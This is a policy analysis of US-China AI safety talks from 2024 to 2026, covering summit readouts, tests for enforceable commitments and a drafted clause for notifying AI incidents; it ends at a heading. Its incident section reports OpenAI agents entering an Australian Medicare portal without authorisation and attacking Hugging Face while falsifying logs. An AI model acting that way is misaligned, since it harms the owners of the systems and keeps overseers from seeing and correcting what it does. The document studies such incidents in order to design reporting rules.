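# Turning the US-China AI Safety Dialogue into Commitments Enforceable in Both Countries

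## What has been agreed so far, and what would make it enforceable

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Since 2024 their governments have held official talks, on and off, about the dangers of such models. For example, a model could escape its operators' control or help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. In 2026 these talks became a standing dialogue, and the two presidents agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither step yet requires any agency or company in either country to do anything.

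Summit outcomes differ in what they require of each government, though reporters tend to call them all "agreements". A dialogue is a series of official talks in which the two sides exchange views and neither has to act afterwards. An understanding is a position that both leaders state, aloud or in a readout (the summary a government publishes after a meeting), without legal duties or a procedure for carrying it out. A commitment is an obligation that specifies who must do what, and when. It becomes enforceable in both countries once each has a rule that its own authorities can apply to the agencies or companies concerned, with a consequence for those that don't comply.

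### The official channel, 2024 to 2026

- 14 May 2024, Geneva. The two governments held their first official talks on AI, with foreign-policy officials leading both delegations. Each side published its own account afterwards. The Americans had complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about US technology restrictions. There was no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Joe Biden left office.

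- 16 November 2024, Lima. Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House readout. The Chinese summary of the meeting carried the same point. Neither government added a procedure.

- May 2026, Beijing. President Donald Trump made the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, and the two sides agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), gave "fairness and reciprocity" as its basis. The phrase matters because the later AI talks sit under it. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and concluded that the governments did not mean the same thing by it.

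- 23 to 25 September 2026, Washington. Xi made a state visit, and both governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), counted no major breakthroughs but reported analysts' view that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met for about an hour beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. US officials came home describing an understanding about humans in military decisions, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

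### The two texts of September

The United States and China have published passages on AI that match almost sentence for sentence. A few weeks before the Washington summit, hardly anyone would have expected an AI item. Trump had called the fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called the same fears a scare tactic to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

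The US passage is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times quoted its wording in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese passage is item seven in a list of eight outcomes. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the full list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and ChinaTechNews traced the passage's wording to the State Council, China's cabinet.

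| | US fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

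The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, and the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to a statement Mint quoted in *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence" itself. The difference is harmless while officials are only exchanging views, but it could weaken a duty to report accidents. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, so an official who didn't want to report an accident with an ordinary model could argue that no "SI incident" had taken place.

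The dates differ by one preposition. Strictly, "by November" means no later than 31 October, though probably nobody meant that. China's Commerce Ministry gave a third version on 28 September, "before the end of November", as Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry also placed the dialogue within the existing trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said a first session had already taken place. That fits with Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published during the pre-summit trade talks, and with the word "next" in both September texts. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cited the US administration for "inaugural" talks in November, so the two sides may be counting sessions from different starting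 points.

The texts agree on the incident channel, mostly because they contain so little about it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other. InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the US announcement, added that the channel had no starting date. Neither passage specifies an office to send or receive a warning, a time limit for sending one, or whether AI companies must first tell their own government. Without those company reports, a government may have nothing to pass on.

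Under the last item on the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces are to sign, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. This is still only a promise to write something, with a soft deadline, but unlike the AI passage, it identifies the institutions and the kind of document they are supposed to produce.

Bessent later suggested that the talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable autonomous AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reported. In a New York speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, the newspaper's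 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a weaker commitment, with the two sides agreeing "in principle to explore" an incident-notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. The weaker wording may just be a reporter's paraphrase. Without an operating document to check, outsiders can't tell whether the plan shrank.

### Shenzhen: the American account and the Chinese one

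The most concrete claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and second that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

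A drone that selects and attacks a single truck without anyone approving the strike would break the first rule. It would very likely comply with the second, since one truck is not a major operation and a human presumably launched the operation the drone belongs to. The word "involved" is also vague. A person could be involved by approving each strike, by watching a screen with the power to intervene, or by having set the targeting criteria a week earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that without defined limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

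China's readout contains no military point. The full Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), presents Xi's remarks, Trump's remarks and what the two sides agreed separately. The AI sentence is among Xi's remarks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates it as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence is about AI in general and uses the verb "should". Trump's remarks in the Chinese version include a wish for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The paragraph on what both sides agreed contains only an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also lists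 this plan, with no date and no mention of AI.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue one written declaration in Shenzhen that day. According to Global Times's summary in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, it concerns nuclear war, nuclear risks and proliferation.

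Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Readouts are selective, and an omission is not a denial. But Lima left a much stronger record in 2024, because both governments put the sentence about nuclear weapons in their own summaries and each can now quote the other. An American who wanted to hold the Chinese military to the Shenzhen understanding would have only American statements to quote.

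BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the reported agreement to an interview Trump gave to NBC, but the quotations in the article are weaker than its headline. Trump thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition". A day later he went further, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Trump's claim of an agreement on guardrails is therefore well documented, but the word "minimum" depends on one outlet's account of an interview, and the Chinese readout does not confirm any guardrails.

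It is less clear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen summit mentions a separate session, nor does the press coverage. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the Board of Trade, another product of the 2026 summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, The Straits Times reported. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would itself advance the AI dialogue, and The Korea Times had guessed in September that "the next exchange" meant the presidents' November meeting. Most likely, the leaders' hour together counted as the exchange, though officials may also have met without announcing it.

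Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The November coverage of that meeting contains no AI agenda. The action plan and the guardrails are the obvious items to include, but neither has a public deadline. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements turn into working arrangements, which seems a fair measure for AI too.

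### Binding between states, enforceable at home

If the two presidents signed a page on AI in Miami, it might bind the two countries under international law but give no court or regulator anything to apply. It might also give courts or regulators something to apply without being binding under international law.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. An agreement is a treaty if the parties meant to create legal duties, whatever its title. Each party to a treaty owes the others good-faith performance and cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. An agreement made without intent to create legal duties is a non-binding instrument and creates only political expectations.

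Even an oral promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to it. So the lack of a written text does not by itself prevent the Shenzhen understanding from being binding. The bigger problem is that neither side has shown any sign of intending to create a legal duty, and only one side has described the understanding's content.

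A commitment is enforceable at home if a country's own authorities can make people comply with it. A country can be bound internationally by an obligation that its own courts will not enforce, as the case of José Medellín shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of Medellín and other Mexican nationals because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. Nobody seriously disputed that the ruling bound the United States internationally. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that Texas courts did not have to follow it because no act of Congress had made it domestic law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

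More commonly, a rule is enforceable within one country but is not a commitment to the other. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. American companies must obey them, but the United States owes China nothing under them and can withdraw them at any time.

The United States and China could make commitments enforceable in both countries without a treaty by signing a non-binding document and then each adopting a matching domestic rule. Neither country would be legally bound to the other, so either could repeal its rule without breaking a legal promise.

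### Five tests for any outcome

The following questions can be put to a readout, a memorandum or a treaty alike.

1. Is there an agreed text? Both sides must have accepted the same words, or at least published words that match.
2. Does a named actor have a duty? "The two countries" is too vague. An office, a ministry or a defined class of companies would do.
3. Is there a domestic rule behind it? In each country, some law, regulation or order must reach that actor.
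4. Could the other side detect a breach? If compliance and violation look the same from outside, the promise rests on trust.
5. Is there a consequence? A fine, a lost licence or a suspended benefit would count, if it follows from the breach.

| Test | Lima statement (2024) | Incident channel (September 2026) | Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Partly: the same point in two readouts | Partly: near-identical sentences in two texts | No: only Bessent's spoken account |
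| Named actor with a duty | No | No | No |
| Domestic rule | None cited by either side | None cited by either side | None cited by either side |
| Way to detect a breach | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated | None stated |

American policy already overlaps with both understandings on human control, which qualifies the third row. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review included a promise to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, and the 2023 version of a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Both policies predate the understandings, and the executive branch can rewrite either one on its own. They are evidence that the United States could comply, but they are not rules that China could rely on.

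The tests are arguably too harsh on the incident channel when it comes to emergencies that both governments want to discuss. A hotline is useful then even if nobody has a duty to answer it, and some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz noted. If a runaway AI agent based in one country is attacking hospitals in the other, both governments want to talk, and a working line is most of what they need. The channel is much less useful if the first government would prefer to hide what happened, say because the accident exposes a secret model or embarrasses a favoured company. With no duty to report, that government would stay silent, and with no definition of an incident, the other side couldn't tell whether the silence meant that nothing had happened.

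For those cases, the channel would have to include a duty to report incidents. An invented example shows a duty that would come close to passing the five tests. Both governments publish the same definition of a serious incident. A developer whose model breaks into outside computer systems must tell a named national office within three days, and that office must pass the basic facts to its counterpart within one more day. A developer that conceals the incident pays a fine under its own country's law. The victim of a break-in will often notice it independently, which gives the other government some chance of discovering that an incident went unreported. The weak point is the office's duty to notify its counterpart, because fines work on companies but neither government is likely to fine its own office for reporting late. That failure would need a different consequence, such as the other government's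 right to suspend its own notifications.

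## Choosing a commitment and wording it so that a breach can be recognised

The United States and China could promise each other anything from a regular exchange of testing methods to a halt in training new models. Some of these promises would require almost no sacrifice. With others, a country could lose its position in AI if the other side cheated, so its government has to consider beforehand whether it would notice the cheating.

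### Five possible commitments, from the least demanding to the most

The least demanding commitment is to exchange testing practices, with each government showing the other how it checks models for dangerous abilities. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would start with cyberattacks, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Even this exchange is risky, because a test for a dangerous ability can teach the other side how to build it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. A breach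 of a promise to "exchange practices" is hard to recognise, since a government could hand over outdated slides and claim to have complied. It would help to specify a document and a date, such as the current test protocol for biological risks by 1 March.

Incident notification is more demanding, because a government has to tell its rival about something that went wrong. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) would add shared definitions, routine exchanges between incidents and a joint review after each one. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) would also let the two sides warn each other of major training runs and new AI-enabled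 military systems, which is much more demanding because it would reveal plans as well as accidents.

A promise to test models before release would put a duty on companies. Chinese regulators already require registration and testing, and the major American laboratories have agreements for pre-release evaluations with CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre. A text that requires only "testing" would delay a release until the tests are finished, but it would not require a company to withhold a model that fails.

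Keeping humans involved in specified decisions slows a military somewhat. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported two versions of such a commitment from a long-running unofficial dialogue. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems.

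The most demanding commitments limit development or release. Under one proposal, Plan A, both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, doubts China would accept it, because Beijing may see such a deal as a hidden way to contain its rise and is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control needs.

The order is only approximate. If neither government wants to let AI launch nuclear weapons, a ban would require them to give up almost nothing, so it may be easier to agree on than pre-release testing. A small poll by Kimmel is consistent with this. He asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate twelve topics for official talks, from 1 to 5, on feasibility and on value. The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of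 new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics also included AI-enabled chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, and asked about topics for discussion, which are easier to agree on than commitments.

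### How far to go

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, argues for signing nothing. It supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warns that productive talks could drift into binding limits, which would put a side that honours them at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. It warns especially that finance ministries may negotiate "verifiable metrics" because these look good as summit results.

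Sheehan also expects little from binding agreements at present, but for a different reason. He thinks leaders in each country will make the most important decisions internally, based on their own view of national security. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each side makes its own systems safer whatever the other does, and they share what they learn. He would refuse to trade Chinese safety measures for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession won't do it well. He would consider binding agreements a bonus, though he concedes that parallel action may not be enough.

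MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same framework more strictly. They argue that the talks should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms", and that red lines might come later, once some trust has returned. Their model is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi each favoured human control for their own reasons, so they had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

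Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, wants agreed red lines and a "crisis management mechanism". MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state groups. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high and an exchange of best practices would probably stop.

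Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, goes furthest. He wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and place "modest constraints" on US capabilities, while Washington separately tightens chip export controls. This is more a goal than a forecast, since he said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. His reason was that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

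Parallel action works well for things a government would do alone. The United States has good reason to test American models even if China tests nothing. But it has little reason to tell Beijing about an embarrassing accident in an American laboratory, except that it would like to hear about Chinese ones. An exchange of promises would give each government a further reason to send incident notices. MacCarthy and Schonander leave limited room for this, as they would consider "a commitment to reach out" between meetings when something urgent happens.

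Talking without committing also has a downside. Kimmel points out that either government may want talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules while doing nothing.

### What the two treaties count against

R Street bases its argument on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. In R Street's account, Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others were left with navies they had planned around the limits. The second treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

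The naval example is weaker than it seems. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so it did not breach the treaty. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, which gave the other powers time to react. The US Navy had not even built all the ships the naval treaties allowed it, because Congress had not paid for them. The example is still relevant to promises that take years to undo. A navy without battleships needs several years to build them, and a laboratory that paused training for a year could be in a similar position. A government that stopped sending incident notices, however, would have nothing to rebuild.

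The biological case is more serious, since the convention had no inspections and Soviet cheating stayed hidden. But President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. Without the treaty, the United States would probably still have had no such weapons and the Soviet Union would still have had many. The treaty did not disarm the United States, though it may have created false confidence, which is a real harm.

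Both stories are strongest as arguments against a promise that is burdensome to keep and easy to break in secret, but some of the possible commitments are not like that.

| Commitment | What the honest side loses if the other cheats | Would the cheating show? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging testing practices | Some know-how | Partly, because poor material is easy to spot |
| Notifying incidents | Privacy about its own accidents | Sometimes, because victims may notice an incident |
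| Testing before release | Time | Partly, because the release is public but the tests may not be |
| Humans in nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing | Probably not |
| Humans in all major military operations | Speed in combat | Probably not |
| Limiting development | Its position in AI | Perhaps not, depending on what inspectors can see |

The analogy is strongest against limits on development. R Street says that nobody could tell a compliant AI research programme from one that violates a treaty, and if that is right, a secret defector could gain a great deal. The analogy also has some force against a broad promise to keep humans in military operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. An army that kept the promise might therefore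 be slower than one that didn't. The analogy is weaker against pre-release testing. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open source, so American evaluators can download one after its release and test it themselves.

These objections barely apply to exchanging practices or notifying each other of incidents, and R Street supports both kinds of contact. It cites the Cold War hotline as a success for talking. But Washington and Moscow set up that hotline through an agreement they signed in 1963, as Ruhl recounts. In 1971 they signed another, the Accidents Measures Agreement, which obliged each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. Neither agreement limited either country's arsenal.

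R Street's worry about drift is harder to dismiss. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh want their channel to remain open to wider scope and deeper coordination later. Someone who fears drift could reasonably ask for a text that requires a new agreement for any extension.

### Drafting a clause on incident notification

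A breach is easiest to recognise when the text depends on facts that somebody can date or count. The cyber pledge that Xi and President Barack Obama made in 2015 depended instead on intent. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Kimmel calls the pledge unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. For example, a government whose hackers had stolen a turbine design could say that it wanted to study the engines of foreign warplanes rather than help its own companies.

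The following clause expands the earlier invented example, and neither government has proposed it. It goes further than Karson and Koh, who want notices to be voluntary and to impose no enforceable commitments.

1. Trigger. A developer must report when an AI system that it built or runs enters someone else's computer system, in any country, without the owner's permission and without a person having ordered the entry.
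2. Threshold. The duty applies if the system entered belongs to a government or provides health care, energy, water, finance or communications. It also applies if the access lasted more than 24 hours, if the AI system deleted or falsified records of its actions, or if the damage exceeds $10 million.
3. Clock. The developer's time starts when any employee or contractor first has evidence of the entry, including a complaint from the owner. The national office's time starts when it, or any other national agency of its country, has evidence that the trigger and threshold are met.
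4. Deadline. The developer reports to its own country's office within 72 hours. That office notifies its counterpart within 24 hours.
5. Content. The first notice gives the dates of entry and discovery, the country and kind of system affected, whether the access has ended, whether copies of the AI system may still be running outside the developer's control, and whom to call. It leaves out model weights, code and the method of entry. An account of the cause follows within 30 days and must explain any discovery that took longer than 30 days.
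6. Receiving office. Each government names one office, staffs it day and night and acknowledges a notice within two hours. Either office may ask whether an attack in progress comes from an AI system in the other country. The other must answer within 24 hours, even if the answer is that it doesn't know yet.
7. Protection. The receiving government may use a notice to protect computer systems and to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It may not publish the notice, pass it to its own AI developers or use it as grounds for sanctions or prosecution.

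The words "in any country" make the trigger wider than the likely one Triolo suggested to VOA, which was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources "in either country". Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the wider idea of warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. The wider version gives earlier warning, since a model might misbehave in Brazil before it does so in China. But an American ally whose ministry had been hacked might not want Washington to tell Beijing about it. A compromise would be to require the ally's consent before Washington names it.

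The trigger excludes attacks that a person ordered, because no government would report its own espionage. A government could use this exclusion to hide an accident, but doing so would be risky, because if accused of concealment it would have to defend itself by saying that somebody had ordered the attack.

Most published thresholds depend on harm. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under a harm threshold, the first notice may come only after a disaster. The illustrative clause also covers what the AI system did, because an agent that falsifies its logs is worth knowing about even if it caused no harm. Governments would find this harder to accept because it would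 lead to more notices and more embarrassment. The figures of 24 hours and $10 million are arbitrary, but two people looking at the same evidence would usually agree on whether an incident had passed them, while they could argue for months about whether it was "serious".

A staffed office matters because the existing military line, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh. Deciding who should run the office on each side is a matter of choosing counterparts. The developer's duty would need a reporting law in each country.

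The protection paragraph is the weakest part. Triolo thinks how long a channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information, but if the Chinese or American office quietly passed a notice to a laboratory in its own country, the other government would probably never find out. It would therefore be safer to leave the method of entry out of the notice.

### The clause applied to two incidents

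On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, the agent reached non-public parts of the service, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

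The second incident was much larger. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. OpenAI was testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July. It reported the break-in on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore.

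Both incidents would trigger the clause, because the Medicare portal belongs to a government and the Hugging Face attack lasted for days and involved falsified logs. Slightly different wording would exclude one or both. Triolo's "either country" would exclude Australia, and so the Medicare case. A harm threshold like Chan's would almost certainly exclude the Medicare case and might exclude the Hugging Face attack. A rule about "released models" could exclude both, since both began during OpenAI's own training or testing.

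The results also depend on when the 72 hours start. For the first case, the table assumes that OpenAI told a US office the same day it told the Australian government; for the second, it assumes that OpenAI did so on the day of its 21 July report.

| The 72 hours run from | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the event | Deadline 21 June, missed by 81 days | Deadline 14 July, missed by 7 days |
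| The company's discovery | Deadline 3 September at the latest, missed by at least 7 days | Deadline 23 July, met |
| The government's knowledge | Deadline 13 September, still open when OpenAI reported | Deadline 24 July, if the government learned from OpenAI's report |

If the reporting deadline ran from the event, OpenAI could not have met it in the Hugging Face case, because it would have passed six days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A deadline that runs from discovery separates the two cases sensibly, because OpenAI reported one quickly and waited at least ten days to report the other. But it also rewards a company for not looking for incidents. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the Medicare entry, and none of that time would count against it. The illustrative clause requires only an explanation of such a delay. A fine would be stronger, but it would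 also give a company that had just found an old incident a reason to hide it.

Under the third clock, which runs only from the government's knowledge, nobody breaks the rule in the Medicare case, even though 84 days passed. The text would also have to specify whose knowledge counts. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only well after it had been contained and the FBI alerted. So a US agency may have known about the break-in before the company whose agents carried it out. The clause starts the office's time only when an agency has evidence that the trigger is met, including evidence that an AI system was behind the entry. Without that condition, the office would have to report every unexplained hack.

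A deadline that runs from the developer's discovery of a break-in is harder for a foreign government to check than one that runs from the break-in itself. The victim can usually work out when the break-in happened, but the date of discovery is recorded in the developer's internal messages, which only the developer's own government can demand to see. The notice therefore has to give both dates. The foreign government can then check the date of the break-in against the victim's records, and can at least ask about a long gap between the two.

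Under the full clause, OpenAI would have breached the commitment over Medicare but complied over Hugging Face. China would have heard about Hugging Face by 22 July, nine days after the attack ended, which is useful for learning what such models do but too late to serve as an emergency warning. If the target had been a Chinese company, the right to ask in paragraph 6 would have mattered more. Beijing could have asked on 11 July and received a truthful "we don't know yet", and the question would also have prompted someone in Washington to start calling the laboratories. Even this is too slow if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, because leaders might have only minutes. Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for that case.

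### Why nobody could catch a breach of the Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen concerns a graver danger than the notification clause does. But it would be very hard to show that either country had broken it, because the wording varies and nearly every word would need a definition. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also spoke more narrowly of a "major military operation". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, records a third wording from the same interview, that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

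- "Should" expresses advice. A duty would need "must" or "shall".
- "Human" could mean a commander, or a technician with no authority to stop anything.
- "Involved" leaves open how closely a person must supervise. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough.
- "Major" has no measure. Four people at keyboards could cut the power to a city without firing a weapon. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count.
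- "Military" may leave out intelligence agencies. The CIA is a civilian agency and has carried out drone strikes.
- "Decisions", "actions" and "operation" all appear in Bessent's versions, and one operation can contain thousands of decisions.
- "Launched" covers the start of an operation but perhaps not a change of target an hour later.
- "Autonomous" is unclear for a system that gives an officer ten seconds to veto its choice.
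- "SI" may or may not include older targeting software.

Suppose a swarm of Chinese drones sank a ship and an American official alleged a breach. China could reply that an officer had approved the patrol, or that the drones ran on ordinary software. Either reply might be true, and the United States could say the same about its own drones. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

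Sisson's version is easier to work with because it specifies the targets. One could tighten it further to say that neither country's armed forces or intelligence agencies may let an AI system begin a cyber operation against the other's nuclear command network unless a named officer has ordered that operation in writing. The victim of such an attack would have a fair chance of noticing it and could ask to see the order. The accused government could produce the order and admit to a deliberate attack, or admit that an AI system had acted without one, which would be the breach. It could also deny that the attack came from its side, which is often hard to disprove in cyberspace.

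## Finding counterparts who have both expertise and authority

To send China a useful warning about a runaway AI agent, the US government needs people who can recognise such an agent and people with the authority to contact Beijing about it. These two groups mostly work in different agencies, and China has the same problem. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in mid-2026 by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that this split will hold the dialogue back even when both presidents want it to succeed.

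The paper divides frontier model governance into five functions. The first two are technical evaluation, which tests what a model can do, and national-security review, which determines whether those abilities threaten the country. The other three are weighing how a rule would affect the country's own AI industry, settling a common position and presenting it abroad, and having access to the top leaders, who can approve the result. Neither country has one institution that does all five.

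The most damaging part of this is what the Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap, in which the people who can test frontier models are not the people who have power over them. Suppose the two sides wanted to define which models are dangerous enough to report. A diplomat could promise to use a definition but couldn't say whether anyone can measure it, while a tester could say whether it is measurable but couldn't promise anything. The two sides could not settle the definition unless both the diplomat and the tester attended.

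Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing uses the same term for a slightly different problem in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She says much of the expertise is outside government, in companies, universities and specialised safety groups. In her view, reorganising the agencies would not be enough, because officials would still need regular contact with outside experts.

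The Asia Society treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses bureaucracy to explain only why talks can fail even when the leaders want them. The two countries may not need a single institution with all five functions. American delegations to nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union brought together diplomats, military officers and weapons scientists from several agencies, under instructions from the president. The Asia Society itself expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one to two years, with political oversight above technical channels.

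The gap also matters more for commitments that depend on what a particular model can do, such as a promise to exchange tests for biological risks. Biden and Xi didn't need model testers to affirm human control over nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, because that statement didn't depend on any model's abilities.

### Who leads each side now

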